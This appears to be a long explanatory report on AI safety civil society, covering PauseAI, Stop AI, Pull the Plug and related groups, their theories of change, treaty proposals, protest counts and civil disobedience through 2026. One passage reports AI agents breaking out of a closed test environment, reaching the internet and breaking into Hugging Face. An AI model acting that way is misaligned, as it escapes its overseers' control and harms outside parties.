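# AI safety civil society: protest groups, campaigners, watchdogs and research institutes

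## What AI safety civil society is and how it formed

AI safety civil society is the loose collection of charities, campaign groups, research institutes, unions and volunteer networks that try to change how companies build artificial intelligence and how governments control it. Civil society means organisations that belong to neither government nor business. In AI, they range from protest groups that block a company's doors to institutes that write evidence for policymakers.

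Each group works from a theory of change, an often unwritten account of how its actions should lead to the result it wants. Groups that want nearly the same law can disagree about how to get it. PauseAI, an international protest group, wants a treaty that halts the training of more powerful models. Its members expect lawful demonstrations to persuade voters, and voters to persuade politicians. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, expects officials to write better rules if they are given better evidence.

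They also disagree about which dangers to prioritise. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and pollution. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. It does not exist yet, though several companies aim to build it.

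### Two research traditions

Academics use "AI safety" more narrowly, for research on keeping advanced systems under control, and "AI ethics" for research on fairness and accountability. Civil society groups took their concerns from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety tradition to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom held that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that aligning it with human interests must come first. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into an engineering agenda with five parts. Two are reward hacking, where a system earns its score in a way its designers never intended, and scalable oversight, the problem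 of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, gave the field a moral argument for putting extinction risk first.

The ethics tradition grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers ask whether an automated system treats some groups worse than others, who is responsible for the harm, and whether the people affected can find out how the system reached a decision. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields became formally established from the mid-2010s, and AI ethics gained momentum once systems in everyday use began causing visible, documented harm.

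The two camps can interpret the same failure differently. If a hiring system marks down women, a safety researcher will tend to look for the mistake in the objective that engineers gave it, and may be satisfied with better engineering. An ethics researcher will tend to look at the years of biased hiring records behind the system, the employer who bought it, and whether applicants had any say. The ethics researcher is also more likely to want regulation, or a decision not to use the system at all.

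The measured distance between the AI safety and AI ethics camps depends partly on which authors are counted. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp (73.5% of those involving a safety researcher, 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher). These percentages fit a count that excludes every tie to an author who had written on both subjects, so they seem to describe only collaborations between specialists. Authors who had written on both subjects make up 51% of the 4,564 regular authors in the network.

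### ChatGPT and the pause letter

Until 2023, people in both traditions mostly addressed other researchers, companies and officials. In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter about AI calling for more research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone with a browser could try a large language model. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023.

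About a week later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, made a much blunter request in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check. The letter also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

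The request was narrower than many people supposed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale. It suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, since nobody had a direct measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". It answered the objection that rivals abroad would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules.

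The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. It drew on both traditions. Its central questions were about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation, and its footnotes cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote that paper, had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which soon published a reply accusing the letter's backers of dwelling on imaginary futures.

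More than 30,000 people signed the letter. In the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group from the accountability side, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. In May the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the letter inspired the group's name and that its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The letter gave campaigners a demand short enough to fit on a placard, but it is hard to say how much of this campaigning it caused, because ChatGPT had already made AI a common topic of conversation.

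### What became of the demand

No pause followed. Six months on, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) that the letter had succeeded in making people feel safe voicing such fears. He also conceded that the companies were "still going full steam ahead" and that America still had no meaningful regulation. The institute headed its newsletter on the first anniversary *A pause didn't happen. So what did?*

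Within days of the 2023 letter, Yudkowsky objected that a six-month pause was far too short. By autumn 2025 the institute had moved closer to that view, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its statement has gathered about 134,000 signatures, roughly four times as many as the 2023 letter.

Company leaders acted only in 2026, after problems with their own systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision, had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking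 the US government to help slow the automation of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its general direction, all within nine hours according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei still thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious cyberattacks, but he calls the present situation "totally different", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. He also offered less than the signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm it, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model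 training", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list obstacles to even this weaker promise, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Donald Trump.

### Lawful protest, direct action and civil disobedience

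Groups that want a halt differ over how far they will go to get one. Lawful protest, such as marches, rallies, leafleting and petitions, asks somebody else to act. Direct action disrupts the very activity its participants oppose. For example, a blockade keeps staff out of a laboratory whether or not politicians respond. Civil disobedience is open, non-violent law-breaking for a political end by people who accept the penalty.

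Direct action and civil disobedience overlap but are not the same. A heckler who interrupts an industry conference is taking direct action, quite possibly without breaking the law. Someone who sits in the road outside a parliament may well break the law, but does not slow the work of any AI laboratory. Blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters is both direct action and civil disobedience.

PauseAI's organisers forbid law-breaking, so it is not a direct-action group, though people often call it one. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, describes the disruptive tactics of other groups as "extremely counterproductive". Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter came out of PauseAI and wanted to break the law openly. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, the head of the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman. Because of this disagreement, Kirchner and Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024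 and protested at OpenAI's offices. Both PauseAI and Stop AI reject violence.

Pull the Plug, a British group, sits between them. Its members march with PauseAI, but some also burst into industry events. Pull the Plug's *About Us* says its organisers are not against technology or AI, but object to a few American companies deciding how everyone else will live with it. They want the British government to set up citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They also want the results to bind the government.

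### Ten organisations compared

The table lists ten organisations by founding year. One of them, the Midas Project, is a watchdog, meaning a group that monitors companies or governments and publishes their failures.

| Organisation | Founding year | Base | Main demand | Main tactic | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | California | Prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it | Open letters and lobbying | Governments and the public |
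| AI Now Institute | 2017 | New York | Limits on the power of large technology companies | Policy research | US regulators and lawmakers |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2018 | London | Regulation that makes AI serve people and society | Research and public deliberation | British and European policymakers |
| DAIR | 2021 | United States, with staff elsewhere | AI research free from the control of large technology companies | Research led by affected communities | Affected workers and communities, researchers, the press |
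| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | San Francisco | Treatment of extinction risk as a global priority | Expert statements and technical research | Researchers and lawmakers |
| ControlAI | 2023 | London | Ban on superintelligence | Briefings for legislators | British and American legislators |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Utrecht | Treaty that pauses frontier AI development | Lawful protest and volunteer lobbying | The public and legislators |
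| Stop AI | 2024 | San Francisco | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Blockades and other civil disobedience | AI company staff and the public |
| The Midas Project | 2024 | United States | Honest dealing by AI companies, including kept safety promises | Monitoring and public exposure | The press, regulators and the companies |
| Pull the Plug | 2025 | United Kingdom | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and disruption of industry events | The British public and government |

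Five of the ten groups were founded after ChatGPT's release, including all three that hold street protests. The protest groups also mix the two traditions more freely than researchers do. In February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of several AI companies, with about 300 people at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that nobody had to choose between present harms and future catastrophe.

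### Why recruitment rose in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face brought in some recruits, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought in many more. Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had not personally seen it compromise on safety.

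PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, then jumped to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to an October Guardian report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. A 28-year-old bartender who had joined Pull the Plug gave both events as her reasons. PauseAI's London rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Some of the year's growth came from opposition to data centres rather than fear of rogue AI. That opposition increased the supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity, from 400 to 4,000.

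## PauseAI and lawful mass protest

PauseAI, which organised the London rally of 21 November, relies on public pressure to win its treaty.

### From one founder to a federation

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI and recruited its first members on Discord. A handful of people came to its Brussels protest against Microsoft, held over the lunch hour on 23 May 2023. The group chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI (PauseAI, 2023). It asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were prepared. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, recalled that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, came to the British group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

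PauseAI then organised protests around the international AI summits. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, members protested outside the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024. They protested again for the French summit of February 2025, this time with groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June 2025 members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, and British politicians followed with an open letter in August.

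Several organisations now share the PauseAI name. Fournes runs PauseAI Global, which coordinates campaigns, and Meindertsma chairs its board. National chapters such as PauseAI UK are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money. Elmore's PauseAI US works with the others only informally. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that each chapter makes most of its own decisions but adopts a common mission, message and code of conduct. Global can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. By June 2026 the federation had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month.

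### The proposed treaty

PauseAI has rewritten its proposal several times. In an early version, PauseAI (2024) asked every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve each new training run above a certain size, and each release of a finished model after testing it for dangerous abilities. Nobody could train a general-purpose model beyond any of three limits without a guarantee of safety:

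- more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- more than 10^25 arithmetical operations in training
- expected abilities greater than GPT-4's

Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans, would be exempt. If no one ever learns to make more powerful systems safe, the pause would be permanent.

In February 2025 PauseAI (2025) changed the threshold for its proposed pause from a comparison with GPT-4 to a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, and leading models had long since passed that score, so the pause would cover every frontier model in development. PauseAI had also lost patience with ordinary diplomacy, since three summits had produced nothing binding. It called for a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto.

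The April 2026 version contains a different kind of veto (PauseAI, 2026). A sufficiently large coalition of countries could block the release of a superhuman system, even after the agency had found it safe, if they objected to the instructions or values its developers had given it. Miller argues that countries that fear missing out on the benefits need something to bargain with, and that democracies need a way to stop an authoritarian state from using such a system to oppress its people.

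Enforcement would start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors that few companies can make. Inspectors could track the chips from the factory to the data centre, visit sites, and compare each site's electricity use with its declared work. PauseAI proposes adding financial intelligence and incentives for whistleblowers.

Miller leaves the details to other organisations, chiefly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter, with monitoring from 10^22 operations and an absolute limit of 10^24, a tenth of PauseAI's threshold. The treaty would cover any cluster with the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). An executive council, at first just the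 United States and China, would have to act unanimously. Either country could therefore block a decision, whereas PauseAI wants a process that no single country can veto.

PauseAI admits that chip tracking may not work forever. Training gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve, and it might one day be possible to train a dangerous system for a few thousand dollars, perhaps even on a home computer. PauseAI proposes considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on making faster chips. A pause that at first applied only to the largest training runs could therefore end up restricting what computer scientists may publish.

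The group has also changed its emphasis on who should pause first. In 2024 and 2025 it said that individual countries, especially the United States, should pause immediately, though it conceded that none would pause for long alone. Da Rui and Fournes now insist that PauseAI asks for a binding international treaty and never for a unilateral pause. They want to avoid the criticism that the West would stop and China would win.

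### Why PauseAI wants a crowd

Da Rui and Fournes think AI safety has plenty of good arguments but too little support from voters. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk and believes it, but does nothing because her constituents never write to her about AI and acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels, the parliamentarian Saskia Bricmont told them that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

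They list five conditions for a pause: a public mandate that politicians can see, agreement among influential experts and officials, political will in several major powers, a technical plan ready for use, and someone able to turn a sudden event into political action before attention fades. PauseAI works on the public mandate, political will and preparing for sudden events. It leaves expert agreement and most of the treaty drafting to others.

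On this account, a protest mainly signals how many people care and how much. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that political leaders respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Even a clumsy letter to a politician is therefore useful, because it shows that a voter cared enough to write, and policy experts can make the argument. PauseAI's chapters use an online tool, Activoice, that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. This brings in more messages, but a politician who knows how little effort each one took may discount them.

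Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments have agreed to moratoria before, on human cloning for example, without a strong movement behind them. But they argue that companies and governments have far more to gain from AI than they had from cloning, so the political pressure must be greater. That is plausible, but those incentives also make a movement less likely to succeed.

### Miller's plan for Britain

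*One year of PauseAI UK*, a fundraising appeal from June 2026, describes the British version of this strategy (Miller, 2026). Miller pictures the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI as a bell curve. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold. PauseAI UK spends little effort on persuading the public, because Miller thinks that other organisations already do this and that most of the persuasion will come from progress in AI anyway. He wants newly worried people to find a group to join, a protest to attend and a list of useful tasks.

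Britain matters in this plan because London has Google DeepMind's headquarters, large offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and hundreds of safety researchers. The British government also convened the first AI summit, and Miller hopes it could convene treaty talks.

Miller gives practical reasons for keeping to one issue. People who start to worry about advanced AI look for a group that deals with exactly that, and they can tell from PauseAI's name what it wants. The name also makes it harder for organisers to weaken the demand in order to win allies more easily. Members may talk about lost jobs or autonomous weapons, which are easier to imagine than extinction, but he treats these as a way to introduce the larger subject.

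Keeping new members focused on extinction risk is hard. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI.

PauseAI UK's moderate tone reflects the kind of people Miller hopes to recruit. Many members have never campaigned before, which he thinks interests journalists and reassures people who normally avoid politics. The group therefore uses hopeful images, favours no party and tries to sound measured, though its message makes this difficult. At the 2025 mock trial, Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, told Loubser that AI would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids" (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, 2025).

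PauseAI rejects violence on both moral and strategic grounds. Da Rui and Fournes say any link with violence would destroy the movement's legitimacy, so they promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates it. The group had to defend its record of non-violence in April 2026, after somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Goldman reported that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over two years. PauseAI said none of them contained an explicit call to violence, and Elmore said the suspect had never held any role in the group.

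Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both PauseAI and Stop AI, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame the existence of such groups and warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. The case of one alleged attacker cannot settle their disagreement. PauseAI can vet its volunteers but has little control over what a stranger on a public forum concludes from its warnings.

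Miller sketches two routes to a pause, and PauseAI UK is pursuing both.

Under Miller's plan, PauseAI UK would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in each constituency writing to their Member of Parliament and asking for meetings, although 20 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies would total 13,000. Miller's model is the American sugar lobby, a small interest group that politicians find hard to ignore. After an AI disaster, the volunteers would contact every major newspaper and protest daily until the prime minister opened negotiations.

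PauseAI UK was far from either number. In replies under his post, Miller said about 20 people gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. He put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20% with the staff he had and around 50% with ten staff, counting anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at protests.

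In the mass movement scenario, protests would keep doubling in size every seven months. At some point AI would cause a serious but survivable disaster, and millions of people would suddenly understand the danger. PauseAI UK would call a march, a million people would come, and the prime minister would commit to opening talks on a global pause.

### Counting the London marches

The march of 28 February 2026 went from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at "more than 300", in line with Transformer's 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer, reported "thousands",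 far more than any other count. Miller called his own estimate of 300 highly uncertain because the crowd was too large to see all at once.

In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday the 15th, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to the following day. Foot also reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. That figure presumably includes people who only left an email address, since PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups peaked at 681 in a week.

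On 21 November, marchers walked from the BBC's offices to Downing Street with placards such as "AI is an extinction threat". Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak both wrote of "hundreds". These two Turkish outlets describe the February march in almost the same words and probably drew on the same agency report, so their figures are hardly independent. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) gave "roughly 1,000", close to the figure in Mills's report, but did not say who had counted.

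The two crowds may also have had different motives. In February many people talked to Transformer's reporter about data centres, stolen artwork and the power of technology companies. The three November marchers Yeni Şafak quotes all spoke of extinction or the loss of human control. Three people are a tiny sample, but their answers are unsurprising for a march that PauseAI UK organised under its own name.

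### Testing the growth claim

Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled "approximately every 7 months". When a commenter questioned the figure, he said that nobody should take the exact number seriously and that his point was the accelerating growth. The November march allows a rough test. It took place 266 days (about 8.7 months) after the February march. At Miller's rate, attendance would double 1.25 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 2.4.

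Starting from 300 marchers, the prediction for 21 November is therefore about 710. But PauseAI and Pull the Plug had brought roughly equal numbers in February, so the commenter counted only 150 for PauseAI, which Miller thought slightly too low. Starting from 150, the prediction is about 360. The table also gives the actual doubling time for two readings of the November turnout, using 500 for "hundreds".

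| February count | Predicted for 21 November | Doubling time if 1,000 came | Doubling time if 500 came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (PauseAI's estimated share) | about 360 | 3.2 months | 5.0 months |
| 300 (peak of the march) | about 710 | 5.0 months | 11.9 months |
| 500 (claimed for the whole day) | about 1,190 | 8.7 months | no growth |

If 1,000 people came, PauseAI's protests grew faster than Miller had claimed, unless the baseline is Pull the Plug's total for the whole day. If 500 came, the protests grew as fast as claimed only if the baseline is PauseAI's own share of the February crowd. The evidence supports growth, but the counts are too uncertain to confirm any particular rate.

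It is also unclear what drives the growth. Miller said that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he had been busy, and that attendance always depends strongly on organising work. This fits poorly with his view that progress in AI will be the main driver, but it supports his appeal for money, since more staff could organise larger protests. In the autumn of 2026, a famous resignation and a hacking incident may have caused a single jump rather than a lasting trend.

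At Miller's rate, growing from 1,000 marchers to a million would take about ten more doublings, or nearly six years, until the autumn of 2032. Miller relies on a disaster to speed this up. The commenter projected about 10,000 protesters by early 2029 without a disaster, so one would have to multiply the crowd by a hundred to bring it to a million by then.

The commenter then estimated the chance of the whole scenario at 0.5%, the product of a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance of a suitable warning disaster and a 10% chance that the government would respond as hoped. Miller objected that the last two steps are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He also put the chance of such a disaster at 30%.

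Miller is right that the chance of the government responding should be estimated on the assumption that the disaster has happened. He called that chance "fairly high" without giving a number. If it were 50%, the overall estimate would be 7.5%, fifteen times the commenter's figure. But both estimates cover only the chance that the British government offers to negotiate, and the commenter rightly asked how much influence Britain would have over a treaty. The commenter also asked whether such a march would happen without PauseAI. Miller answered that PauseAI will exist in some form whatever donors do, so donors should ask how much larger their money would make the protests.

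### Conferences in Brussels and Washington

At its PauseCon events, PauseAI also trains volunteers to organise groups and lobby politicians. About 60 people came to the first, in London in June 2025, and around 80 from fifteen countries attended one in Brussels in February 2026. PauseAI's page for the three-day *PauseCon London 2026* lists 107 attendees.

The Brussels gathering ended with a public conference in the European Parliament, which PauseAI held with the Czech parliamentarian Ondřej Kolář. Stuart Russell gave the main speech, the panellists came from four political families, and eight members of parliament attended. On 23 February PauseAI also demonstrated outside the building, asking the EU to start negotiating a pause treaty.

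PauseAI's leaders give different accounts of the most useful thing they heard, which came from Brando Benifei, one of the parliamentarians who led work on the EU's AI Act. He spoke about the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to da Rui and Fournes, he suggested extending the code towards conditional limits on developing models beyond certain capabilities, which would be a step towards a pause. Miller writes that Benifei argued the code could cover AI systems that companies use internally, a narrower change that would not be a step towards a pause.

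In April 2026, PauseAI US held a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and met with members of Congress. Elmore was flying to Washington to finish the preparations when Altman's home was attacked, and according to Goldman, she then had to divide her time between the event and questions about the suspect.

### Stop the AI Race and the conditional pause

Stop the AI Race, a campaign led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, addresses its demand to company heads instead of governments. It wants each of them to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. In March 2026 he led nearly 200 people past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and on 11 July about 400 marched there, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'*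 (2026). In July he also led the crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Dario Amodei, a rougher style than PauseAI's.

The demand builds on statements by several company leaders that they would like to slow down but cannot while their rivals carry on. A conditional promise would not require them to slow down unless their rivals promised too, so a leader who refuses to make it would need to explain why. Hassabis came close to making it in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked whether he would support a collective pause and he answered, "I think so." By July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded directly to the campaign.

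A promise that commits a company to so little may also achieve little. If one developer anywhere in the world refuses to pause, the others are no longer bound by their promises. Companies would also struggle to verify that their rivals had "credibly" paused, because OpenAI cannot send inspectors into Google's data centres, let alone a Chinese competitor's. MIRI did not expect participants to simply trust one another, so its draft treaty relies on governments to track the chips. Without something similar, a company that suspected a rival of training in secret could resume its own work and say that the condition had not been met.

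Antitrust law is another obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back a product risk a lawsuit. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Separate public promises are legally safer than a private deal, but Trazzi's condition ties each company's conduct to its competitors', the kind of link the plaintiffs would look for. A government-mandated pause would largely avoid this problem, and a treaty could provide the inspectors, so PauseAI treats promises from company heads as only a first step.

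## Stop AI, Pull the Plug and civil disobedience

Members of Stop AI, the San Francisco group that blocks AI companies' doors, think PauseAI's lawful campaign is too slow. In November 2025, Stop AI organiser Wynd Kaufmyn said that she and her fellow defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. At the growth rate Miller claims, PauseAI UK's crowds would not reach a million until 2032.

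### Why they break the law

Kaufmyn and her fellow defendants justify their actions first as self-defence. Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI, thinks the race to superintelligence is an emergency that justifies breaking the law. Before he chained OpenAI's front doors shut in February 2025, he claimed a "right of necessity" to act non-violently against an imminent threat to life. David Krueger, an AI researcher whose non-profit Evitable has loose ties to Stop AI, made a similar argument when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. He said AI companies had put a gun to everyone's head and expected people to lie down and take it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

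The comparison with rescuing a child from a burning house is weak in two ways. Anyone can see a fire, while AI researchers disagree about whether extinction is likely at all, let alone within three years. Breaking down the door also gets the child out, whereas chaining OpenAI's entrance only delays its staff until the police cut the chain. The February 2025 protest delayed hardly anyone because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed.

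The protesters also want publicity, which does not depend on stopping any work. The defendants readily admitted what they had done and went to court to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI said that for the first time in history a jury of ordinary people would consider the threat of extinction from AI. Using a trial this way has some merit because jurors must sit through expert evidence that politicians can skip, but it works only if the judge allows the evidence and somebody reports it.

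Stop AI's website also claims that non-violent movements can succeed quickly once a large enough group cooperates (Morgan, 2026). Stop AI has never been near that size. KQED describes it as mostly a few people who once shared a house in West Oakland, and about 20 supporters came to each of its two press conferences around Kaufmyn's trial.

### A ban with no end date

Reichstadter had broken the law for other causes before he turned to AI. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He met Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle, through PauseAI, and they founded Stop AI in 2024 after Elmore threw them out. Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, met the two men at a pro-Palestinian protest and started going to their meetings.

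They demand a permanent, binding international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Kirchner argued that nobody can prove that a system smarter than people will stay safe forever. PauseAI, by contrast, would let development resume if researchers learned to make such systems safe. No engineer could meet Kirchner's standard for any machine, so his ban would never end. The standard is reasonable only if a single failure could be irreversible, as extinction would be.

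Members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. After that, the group's best-known protest was one that obstructed nobody.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended the strike because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down.

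Michaël Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet, a former AI student, came from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted only the conditional promise from Demis Hassabis that he later sought from every company head. He had looked for a request that would improve the world and that Hassabis might agree to within weeks, as Waite (2025) reports in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*.

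Hassabis did not agree within weeks, but his answer to Bloomberg in January 2026 came close to the promise. Amodei never met Reichstadter's demands. A colleague had reportedly passed Trazzi's letter to Hassabis, but nobody can tell whether it influenced an answer he gave four months later. He may simply have found a conditional promise easy to make.

It is unclear whether Reichstadter was still in Stop AI when he began his hunger strike. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) lists the strike among the group's actions, but Morgan writes that he had left in August amid internal disputes. In April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Stop AI posted that it had removed both founders in 2025. But Reichstadter stood beside Kaufmyn at the press conference that opened her trial, and Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with the group.

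### Kirchner's disappearance

In the autumn of 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. The group's banners had read "AI Will Kill Us All", but Hall thought people shut down when they got too scared, and he wanted to talk about more than extinction.

Kirchner apparently thought this watered down the message. He stormed out of a planning meeting in November, came back later to ask for access to the group's money, and struck Hall several times in the head when he did not get it, according to Morgan. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but the group expelled him.

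A member of Stop AI warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and on 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", but Stop AI's members told Morgan they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner failed to appear in court on his blockade charges the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. His bicycle and camping gear were missing from his house. When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since, and she used the group's livestream to ask him to get in touch.

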